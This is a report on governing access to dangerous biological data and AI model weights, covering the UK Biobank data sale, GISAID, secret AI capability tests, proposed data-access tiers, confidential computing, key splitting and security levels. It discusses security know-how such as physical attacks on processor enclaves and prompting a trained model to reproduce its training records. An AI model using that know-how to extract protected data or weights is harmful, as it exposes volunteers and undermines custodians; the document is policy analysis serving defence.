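On 14 April an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, warned UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for private sellers. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank, from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that anyone could download free. Three seemed to offer participants' records, and one of these was advertised as covering all 500,000 people.

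Ian Murray, a technology minister, told Parliament that the data could include sex, age, month and year of birth, social and economic status, habits, and measurements from biological samples, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026). The later investigation found only tables and no genomes, contrary to The Next Web's headline.

UK Biobank gives each participant a different code in each project, so its analysts could match even a screenshot to the project that had received the data. They traced the first listing to the Second Xiangya Hospital. According to the lead researcher there, a postgraduate student who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, exported the records and put them up for sale. The analysts traced the third listing to Tongji Hospital, which gave a similar account involving a temporary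 employee.

The second listing's screenshot showed codes from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. But when the lead researcher in Beijing obtained the dataset on offer, it was one that UK Biobank had supplied to a separate project in Shanghai. Nobody has explained how the screenshot and the dataset ended up in the same listing.

Ministers originally spoke of three institutions, but by June UK Biobank had banned four hospitals. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. However, a company working for UK Biobank obtained an extract of real records from the third listing.

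The records in the first and third listings were probably exported after UK Biobank closed the download route in August 2024. The committee believes the people involved altered the records on the platform before exporting them, and they would have had little reason to do that while they could still download the originals. However, the committee gives no dates, and the Second Xiangya Hospital also held an older copy that it had downloaded with permission. In June UK Biobank was still examining access logs that went back to mid-2024 and might be incomplete. The evidence for the second listing is too confused to support even a guess.

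Murray had told Parliament in April that this was "a legitimate download by a legitimately accredited organisation", as quoted in Financial Express' *Medical data of half a million British volunteers put up for sale*. The hospitals' accounts contradict him, as both describe unregistered people using someone else's login. UK Biobank could not verify those accounts, and a hospital would rather blame a student or a temporary employee than a researcher it had vouched for.

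The committee was not fully independent either. All five members already sat on UK Biobank's committees, and its secretary, the charity's general counsel, was one of the executives it interviewed. However, the committee hired an outside risk expert, and its report contains much that embarrasses UK Biobank.

### Seven months without access

On 23 April, UK Biobank closed its platform to all users at the government's request, stopping any calculations still running. Its chief executive, Sir Rory Collins, promised a strict limit on the size of exported files and daily monitoring of exports. UK Biobank told researchers to expect the platform back in early May.

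A size limit is a crude way to protect this kind of data. A table with 100 facts about each of 500,000 people takes about 200 megabytes, at four bytes per fact. A legitimate study that tests ten million genetic variants for links to a disease may produce a results file of 500 megabytes, at 50 bytes per variant. Any limit high enough to allow the results would also allow the table, so a person or program has to inspect the files' contents.

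The committee decided to keep the platform closed until an output check was ready. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, then announced a phased return from September, at first with no downloads of results. A manual check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027. Only researchers and institutions that had completed their training, reports and deletions would regain access.

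The platform was still shut at the end of September. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* reports that more than 20,000 researchers were affected and that some remain barred because they have not removed participants' data from private code repositories. On 22 October Collins said that an independent security company had found the platform met its requirements, but UK Biobank still needed approval from the government and the bodies that control health data. It was still waiting on 13 November, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). By then the closure had lasted longer than the six-month extension UK Biobank had given every project to make up for it.

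By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 volunteers whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing. Those who complained were angriest about hearing the news from the media first.

AI will make output checks harder. A model trained on the participants' records is a legitimate result for a researcher to take away, but the committee warns that someone might later prompt it into reproducing those records. The checker therefore has to decide whether to treat the model's weights as a research result or as a copy of the data.

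### Where each regime failed

The GitHub postings and the missing confirmations of deletion count against licensing. UK Biobank had vetted these researchers, and their institutions had signed the contract. Most of the researchers probably meant no harm, but they put records where UK Biobank could not reliably get them back. A secure platform largely prevents this kind of accident, because researchers have no participant data on their own computers to upload by mistake when they publish code.

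If the exports behind the first and third listings happened after August 2024, the custodian, UK Biobank, was mainly at fault. It controlled the servers and ran them for about 20 months without checking what users exported. People unknown to UK Biobank could work through a colleague's account, and the company that ran the platform looked for suspicious downloads only after they happened. The outside expert thought UK Biobank might never have learned of the sales without the anonymous email.

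The contract forbade everything the sellers did, so it failed in these cases too. But it bound the hospitals, and UK Biobank had never vetted the student or the temporary employee. The threat of a ban gives an institution a reason to supervise its staff, but it does much less to deter someone who is about to leave.

A supporter of custody could fairly say that UK Biobank's platform was only half built. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with scientists' comments, thought that stopping downloads of individual records would fix a weakness "built on trust". But the platform was left half built because checking was expensive, thousands of researchers needed their results, and the automated system was repeatedly expected in about a year. Other custodians will face the same pressures.

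Even a finished platform has limits. *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026), published in Nature, points out that remote analysis cannot fully prevent misuse by authorised users, and calls for an international agreement on auditing and penalties. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, likewise argues that oversight must continue after researchers gain access and that institutions must answer for what happens to the data.

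During the emergency, UK Biobank could stop every export from its platform within a day, but it had no such control over about 1,200 unfinished projects that still held downloaded records. Those projects could presumably keep working while platform users waited, which is an advantage of having one's own copy.

The comparison with model weights is imperfect because a partial leak of health records still does harm. Leaking a tenth of the records exposes a tenth of the volunteers, whereas a tenth of Heron's weights would be almost useless. Stopping a leak halfway therefore does more good with health records than with a dangerous collection in which a few pages matter most.

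### GISAID

Access rules can increase sharing as well as restrict it. Indonesia suffered badly from bird flu in the mid-2000s, and around the start of 2007 it stopped sending virus samples to the World Health Organization. It objected that foreign companies were using the samples to make vaccines the country could not afford. Scientists in many countries had a related complaint about open genetic sequence databases, where anyone could take their data anonymously and publish first.

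GISAID, a database for influenza sequences, opened in 2008 with terms meant to answer these complaints. Access is free, but users must identify themselves and agree to credit the laboratories that supplied the data, try to work with them, and share the sequences only with other registered users. Users download copies, so GISAID combines a single gatekeeper with licensed holders. The terms mainly protect scientists' credit and do little to stop someone who wants to misuse a virus.

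When COVID-19 arrived, laboratories already knew and trusted GISAID. By the spring of 2023 it held more than 15 million sequences of the virus, from most of the world's countries. Open databases held fewer, though still millions, and many laboratories in poorer countries preferred GISAID. This is good evidence that binding terms can persuade people to share data they would otherwise keep. It is hard to say how much of GISAID's lead came from its terms, because health agencies also used it out of habit and because everyone else did.

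GISAID banned users from redistributing sequences, so researchers could not freely republish its data alongside their results or build it into other public tools. Because of these limits, hundreds of scientists signed an open letter in early 2021 asking colleagues to use the open databases as well.

A sharper dispute followed in March 2023 over genetic data from the Wuhan market where many of the first known patients had worked or shopped. Chinese scientists had uploaded the data, and an international group downloaded it and found traces of raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in samples that had tested positive for it. The data then disappeared from view, and GISAID temporarily suspended the group's accounts. It said the group's members had broken the terms by getting ahead of the scientists who supplied the data. The group replied that it had offered to collaborate.

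GISAID could suspend the group without going to court, so the group depended on the same organisation that had written the rules, accused it of breaking them and decided the penalty. In April 2023, the journal Science reported wider complaints that outsiders could not tell who governed GISAID or why some researchers lost access. Virologists can hardly do without the database, so even a short suspension may discourage people from criticising GISAID or testing the limits of its terms.

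### Keeping AI tests secret

In 2024, researchers led by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of dangerous AI capabilities with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They aimed to test knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need, and removed questions they judged too sensitive. Anyone can download the questions and answers, but the researchers shared their collection of biology papers, meant for making models forget the subject, only on request.

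Publication let outsiders find faults in WMDP. *Deep Ignorance* found that models could answer about a third of the biology questions from the options alone, without reading the question. A model might pick the longest option, for instance. The paper uses the remaining 868 questions as a stricter test. If WMDP had been secret, laboratories might have continued to treat some of those correct answers as evidence of biology knowledge.

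SecureBio and others introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025, and OpenAI's o3 outperformed most experts on it. Its 322 questions cover practical laboratory problems, such as what went wrong with an experiment shown in a photograph. Each requires selecting every correct statement from a list, so guessing rarely works. The questions are closer to dangerous know-how than WMDP's, and the owners have kept most of them private, sharing them with selected developers and evaluators.

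Because the test is secret, outsiders have to take the owners' word that the answers are right, that the sample of experts was fair, and that nobody with a stake in the scores has seen the test early.

In November 2024 Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a mathematics test made up of very hard original problems that it kept secret. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the test. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see most of the solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known this.

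Epoch AI said its contract had prevented an earlier announcement, and admitted that it should have bargained harder for openness. It also said OpenAI had verbally promised not to train on the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the promise. The public version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, but that version differed from the one OpenAI had announced, and the set of problems had also changed.

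Confidence in the score suffered because Epoch AI had kept the problems from every developer except the one that was paying, and readers in December had no way to know this. A test of weapons knowledge would raise a similar concern, except that a developer would usually want a low score rather than a high one.

To remedy this, Epoch AI withheld the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI, but a sample that small can reveal only a large advantage. A model that can really solve 25% of such problems would score between about 13% and 37% on 50 of them in 95% of tests, so the test would not reveal a gain of a few points from training on the others. Early disclosure of who paid and who had access would have let readers discount the result themselves.

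The owner of a secret test also has to trust whoever stores it. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* reports that Hugging Face confirmed the intruder in the July 2026 breach reached five datasets apparently related to cyber tests.

### The COVID-19 objection

Withholding data can lead to deaths if the people who need it are trying to stop an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, applies this objection to the Biosecurity Data Levels that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for dangerous new biological data. Early in the pandemic, researchers measured how mutations in the virus's spike protein affected how tightly it bound to human cells and how well it escaped antibodies. The proposal would place its tightest restrictions on this kind of data, which links changes in the genetic sequence to changes in what the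 virus can do.

Vaccine developers needed information about the virus very early. Scientists published the first genome on 10 January 2020, and Moderna and BioNTech were designing vaccines well before the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic in March. Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that vaccines prevented almost 20 million deaths in their first year, or about 380,000 a week on average. If a committee had taken a week to approve access to the data, and this had delayed vaccination by a week, the delay could have caused more deaths than most imaginable attacks.

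Bloomfield and colleagues recommend expert panels that could lift restrictions during an outbreak, when health agencies need data immediately. The blog post calls this welcome but unlikely to work in time, because a panel would have had to recognise the emergency in January, when nobody knew how far the virus would spread and the panel might not yet have met. An automatic exception would not require a panel to meet, but it would still need a trigger. If the trigger had been the World Health Organization's declaration of an international emergency on 30 January, the restrictions would have lasted for almost three weeks after the first genome appeared.

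The objection is weaker for the first vaccines than for later work. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine by 13 January, three days after the genome was published, using the sequence and earlier research on related viruses. Measurements of spike mutations did not exist yet, so a rule that restricted only those measurements and left ordinary genomes open would probably not have delayed the design. But the rule might well have slowed work on antibody treatments and new variants, because researchers needed to know quickly which mutations mattered.

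GISAID's experience suggests that registration need not take long in an emergency, since thousands of laboratories had accounts before the pandemic began. A custodian of more dangerous data could similarly vet vaccine developers and public health laboratories in advance and give them access on the first day of an outbreak. This would still exclude laboratories that had never worked on such viruses, even if one of them had a useful idea.

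## Designs that combine custody with licences

A custodian could keep dangerous data in one place and let many laboratories use it by vetting vaccine developers in advance. Alternatively, a central board could write the rules and leave universities to apply them, or many licensees could hold encrypted copies of a model while a few custodians control the key. Parts of these designs already work, but nobody appears to have combined them for dangerous data or frontier weights.

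### Five levels of pathogen data

Bloomfield and colleagues propose Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which sort new biological data by what an AI model could learn from it. Despite the similar name, BDLs are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels.

| Level | What a model could learn | Examples | Main conditions of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern | Almost all biological data | None |
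| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Viral genomes and protein structures | Managed access, logs of use, limits on how fast users can download |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Measurements of how viral proteins bind to different animals' tissues | Verified identity, a physical security key, watermarked copies |
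| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, and evade immunity or treatment | Laboratory measurements linking mutations to these properties | Approval of the particular use, and work in a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Data on variants that experiments have shown to be more dangerous | Screening beforehand, and the closest monitoring |

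Each level keeps the technical controls of the levels below it. A supplier can watermark even a genetic sequence, because several three-letter groups of DNA code for the same building block of a protein. Choosing among these groups lets the supplier write a hidden mark that leaves the protein unchanged and can be used to trace a leaked copy. The mark may not survive editing, and a thief might plant someone else's. At BDL-3, custodians would also add decoy records that no legitimate project needs and that trigger an alarm when opened.

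Bloomfield and colleagues say that the vast majority of data would stay in BDL-0, but give no percentage. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that they want to protect only a "narrow band". The amount of data covered varies by level. A new genome from an ordinary influenza strain belongs in BDL-1. Most of the 15 million coronavirus sequences on GISAID would also have belonged there if the rules had applied in 2020 and governments had not lifted them for the outbreak. GISAID users already had to register, so BDL-1 might have changed little for them. BDL-3 and BDL-4, which would move researchers onto a controlled platform, cover much less data.

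The scheme assumes that a model mainly learns what its data directly describe. Some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will function. If that approach works widely, restricting laboratory measurements will achieve less, and governments will have to choose between accepting the risk and restricting far more sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that they would then have to revise the levels. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), also considers it unresolved whether controls on human pathogen data would be enough.

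The US Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules, specifying virus families, types of data and quantities. A project's lead researcher would classify the data before collecting any. An institutional or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Researchers could appeal to an independent body.

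These procedures respond to complaints about the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Its committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and scientists have found some decisions arbitrary and almost impossible to appeal. The proposal does not specify the length of the new deadline. Its rules would also bind private laboratories, which much of American biosafety policy does not cover.

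All this is still a proposal. In December 2025 Pannu, who co-wrote it, asked Congress to have the White House science office formalise a framework for biological data (Pannu, 2025). *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026) discusses enforcing it through NIH grant conditions or a federal mandate. According to the paper, American laboratories produce most of the high-level data. A purely American rule could therefore cover most of it, but scientists elsewhere would depend on American decisions.

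### Four levels of biological tools

NTI published a parallel scheme for AI tools trained on biological data, such as protein-design models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets the checks on a user according to the tool's risk and whether the user receives the tool itself.

| Risk | Example | To receive the full model | To use it through an API |
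|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether two proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Learned from varied sequences across many forms of life, but without laboratory validation | An identifiable, legitimate user | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of one gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | The same, with a reason for access | An identifiable, legitimate user |
| 4, high | Learned from genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data to validate it | The same, with a specific project | The same, with a reason for access |

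Hosting a tool lowers the required check by one level, because the host can watch for unusual use and keep the safeguards in place. The level rises if the tool's developers used new experimental data, or if the tool produces designs unlike anything in nature or works across many organisms.

The basic check for a legitimate user confirms an email address or telephone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. Users who must also have a reason for access would show identity papers or take a video call, and provide some evidence that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications. For a specific project, the reviewer would look at grant documents or institutional approval, or contact someone else at the institution who knows the plans.

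The checks follow those used by companies that sell synthetic DNA, which often ask for more when a customer orders a dangerous sequence. NTI's scheme can be lighter because a computer model cannot produce physical material. But the basic check is still weak, because most students have a university email address. No check on the original applicant would have caught the student who reportedly took UK Biobank records in China, who used a colleague's account.

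Licences would control what happens after a download. A user of a level 2 tool could pass it on to others who qualify, but nobody could pass on a tool at level 3 or 4. Carter and Butchello suggest requiring a real signature instead of a click for the riskier tools. They based the framework on six case studies and on interviews and a workshop with experts. They do not report testing how many malicious applicants the checks would stop or how many honest ones they would turn away.

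### Downloads and research environments

Verified download is already used in biology. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structure, on its servers, but gives the weights only to people who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. In November 2024, days after this scheme began, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a model of similar accuracy that anyone can download, so DeepMind no longer controls who can have that kind of capability.

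A developer can also restrict a model temporarily. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released its large language model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings before Z.AI offered broader access through an API, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave it time to find problems while it could still withhold the model, but the protection ended when it published the weights.

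Some secure research environments for health data are stricter than UK Biobank's platform was. OpenSAFELY, which is used to analyse patient records in England, has researchers send their code to the data. It keeps a public log of every job, and staff check results before releasing them. UK Biobank's platform had no output check. Bloomfield and colleagues cite OpenSAFELY as a precedent for pathogen data, along with DNAnexus, the company whose technology UK Biobank's platform uses.

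Bloomfield and colleagues would forbid researchers who train AI in such an environment from exporting the weights if the training data were highly hazardous. The environment would then have to host the finished model too, and would need far more computing power than most health platforms have.

The same approach can give researchers access to a model's internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic service, lets researchers send experiments to large models on its computers and get the results back. It hosts models whose weights are already public, so it demonstrates the technique but has not had to keep any weights secret.

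### Hardware that hides the weights

A licensee may need to run Heron in its own building, perhaps because its questions are sensitive. Confidential computing could allow this without letting the licensee read the weights. It uses processors that keep a program and its data in a protected area, which even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

Heron's developer would encrypt the 800-gigabyte file and send it to the licensee. The licensee's server would then produce a report of which software it was running, signing it with a secret that the manufacturer built into the processor. If the report matched the approved software, the developer would send the decryption key directly into the protected area. Heron could answer questions there, and the developer could require a new key every month. A licensee that broke the terms would lose the use of its copy, whereas under an ordinary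 licence the developer would need the licensee's cooperation to stop that use.

Google has sold something similar since 2025. Customers can run its Gemini models in their own data centres on Nvidia processors, with confidential computing to protect the customers' prompts and Google's weights. This shows the method is practical for ordinary business, where the customer has little reason to attack its own machine.

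A hostile licensee is harder to defend against, because it has physical access to the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers used such access and cheap equipment to extract secrets from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD server processors. Both companies say their protection does not cover such physical attacks. Until that changes, locked hardware is safer in a trusted data centre than in a licensee's own building. Locked hardware also does nothing to prevent distillation.

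Confidential computing might also let evaluators test a secret model with secret questions. In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Neither the model's owner nor the test's owner had to show its property to the other. The pilot worked, but it used a small public model and harmless questions, so it provides little evidence about cost, speed or security at the scale of Heron.

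### Splitting the key

Whoever holds the decryption key decides who can run the encrypted copies. A developer can split the key among several custodians so that no single body has that power. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for doing this in 1979.

Suppose the key is the number 42, and any three of five custodians should be able to recover it. The developer picks a curve that starts at 42 when x = 0, such as 42 + 5x + 3x², and gives each custodian one point on it. At x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 the curve has the values 50, 64, 84, 110 and 142. Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three custodians can calculate where it starts. With only two points, infinitely many curves remain possible, each with a different start. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, so that two custodians together learn nothing about the key.

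If each custodian has an independent 5% chance of losing its share to the same thief in a year, the chance that the thief gets at least three of the five shares is 0.12%. The arrangement also works when some custodians are absent. If each is unavailable 10% of the time, at least three are available more than 99% of the time. Both figures are much worse if the custodians use the same software or answer to the same government.

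ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, has followed a similar rule since 2010. At least three of seven designated people must take part before it can use the master key that protects the domain name system. Anthropic announced a simpler version in May 2025, which requires two people to authorise access to its weights. No developer appears to have said publicly that it shares control of a frontier model's key with outside custodians.

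Splitting the key protects only the encrypted file. Once three custodians release the key to a server, the weights are only as safe as that server. An employee who already has an unencrypted copy can use it without the custodians.

### What each holder's security must withstand

RAND's five security levels, defined by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues in 2024, describe the attackers that a holder of weights should be able to stop.

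| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of their operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
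| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security company Irregular, summarises a RAND report that the company's chief executive co-wrote. It counts 38 distinct kinds of attack that a holder of weights has to consider. RAND's main recommendations include keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems, letting fewer people reach them, and hiring outsiders to test the defences. These recommendations favour central custody, because each new licensee adds systems and people.

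Level 5 may be out of reach for most licensees. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) concentrate on work that a holder must plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. Their security architecture includes a physical limit on outgoing data, like the daily cap suggested for Heron's custodian.

A licensee that also received training methods would have more to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 kinds of attack on technical know-how. It proposes a separate set of five security levels for this, because securing a single file would not stop someone from passing the know-how on in a short conversation.

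Developers do not yet have a finished security standard to write into a licence. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, listed a talk on a RAND standard for security level 3 at a workshop in July. The same month it published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), and took comments until 25 September. The comparison between one custodian and fifty licensees also depends on the yearly chance of a leak, and no one has shown how to estimate that from a security level.

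In a combined system, participants need different levels of security. The sites that decrypt the weights need the strongest protection, and each key custodian has to guard one share of the key. A researcher who sends in code and receives checked results never has the weights, so a theft from her laptop would expose only her results and perhaps her login.

### One request through a combined system

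Suppose Dr Owusu, a virologist in Accra, needs to use a model called Plover for six months to choose antibodies for a treatment. Plover is an invented model, trained on BDL-3 data, that predicts which mutations help a virus evade antibodies. A licensed research centre in West Africa holds an encrypted copy of it, and five custodians in different countries hold shares of the key.

| Step | What happens | Failure it should prevent | Status of the method |
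|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Owusu submits her plan and grant papers, and a colleague confirms them | An applicant inventing a project | DNA suppliers use similar checks, but NTI's version is a proposal |
| Decision | A regional committee answers within 14 days, and an outside panel hears appeals | A custodian judging its own dispute, as GISAID did | Proposal |
| Release of the key | Three custodians agree, and the centre's server proves what software it runs | A licensee posting readable weights, as happened to Mistral | The parts work separately, with no known joint use for frontier weights |
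| Login | Owusu uses a physical security key and a face check | Somebody borrowing her account, as reported at the Second Xiangya Hospital | Security keys are common, but the face check is a proposal here |
| Analysis | The centre runs her code and monitors the log | Weeks of unnoticed use, as with Mythos Preview | Working on some health platforms |
| Export | Software and a reviewer inspect her results | Restricted data leaving among the results, as at UK Biobank | Working for privacy, but a proposal for biosecurity |
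| Expiry | Her login stops working after six months | A missing confirmation of deletion, as with 700 UK Biobank institutions | Working on hosted platforms |

Most of the seven steps guard against different threats, so multiplying all their failure rates would be wrong. The application check, for example, cannot stop someone who borrows Owusu's account after she has been approved. If the login check, the monitoring and the export check each miss one such intruder in five, and they fail independently, one in 125 gets through all three (0.2³). If Owusu herself is dishonest, the login check is useless, and one in 25 such users gets through the other two.

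The system also takes fourteen days, which is reasonable for a six-month project but far too long in the first weeks of an epidemic. Owusu's laboratory would therefore need advance approval for emergencies. The custodians would also need to prepare, because three of them must be available and willing to act.

### Costs, careers and unequal access

At the 2024 price of processors, keeping one copy of Heron available all year would cost about $250,000, excluding salaries. Many biological models are small enough to run on a single processor, which would cost about $16,000 a year. But academic grants usually end after a few years, and a hosted tool needs money and maintenance for as long as people use it. Organisations in NTI's case studies also mentioned legal fees and the staff time needed to verify users.

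Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform, with users covering part of the running costs. A shared platform spreads the cost over many tools but brings back the risks of a central hub. NTI asks funders to offer cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. When Microsoft published a study in 2025 on how well DNA suppliers detect AI-designed sequences, it placed the sensitive data and tools with IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation that decides who may see them. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme, an expense few university laboratories could afford.

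Academics have little professional reason to accept this work. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher who sits on promotion committees says that the committees reward publications, open code and open weights. Academics took years to get credit for open-source software, and most committees still would not count a restricted release as comparable. Many journals and funders also require authors to share data and tools openly. The Microsoft study avoided this requirement because *Science* published it with restricted access to some materials. A funder could do the same for other studies by making managed access a condition of a grant and paying for it, which would work faster than waiting for promotion committees to change.

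Checks on legitimacy tend to favour well-known institutions. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a tool, five of them malicious, and the reviewers catch 80% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuse 2% of the honest ones. They stop four malicious applicants and turn away about 200 honest ones. If most of those 200 work at new or poorly funded institutions in Africa, Asia and Latin America, the scheme is seriously unfair even though its overall error rate is low. Carter and Butchello's interviewees recommended flexible criteria and human reviewers. Hosting can also help, because a laboratory without powerful computers gains little from permission to download a model.

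Some researchers may not want to identify themselves. Interviewees warned that foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by the US government, and that people working on politically sensitive subjects might fear losing their funding if officials knew what they were studying. Foreign laboratories also have reason to doubt that an American host can keep its promises, since the US government cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026. Licensed national bodies would reduce dependence on an American host, but more places would hold the weights.

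The hardest disagreement is over who should judge. NTI leaves much to the good faith of developers and platforms. Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral body that neither funds the research nor opposes it. Toh and Jain, who propose three tiers of access to AI systems in general, compare developers, regulators and independent evaluators. Developers can classify their own models quickly, but nobody verifies the result. Regulators have more authority but tend to be slow and use crude thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, working to a common international standard.

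Independent evaluators can test a model's abilities, but they have no comparable test for an applicant's intentions. The people who know an applicant best are usually colleagues at the same institution, who may also want the project to go ahead. A distant panel is more impartial but knows less, and may rely on famous names and long publication lists. Local review with a right of appeal to an outside body seems the best compromise, provided that body also audits approvals, because a malicious applicant who is approved will not appeal.
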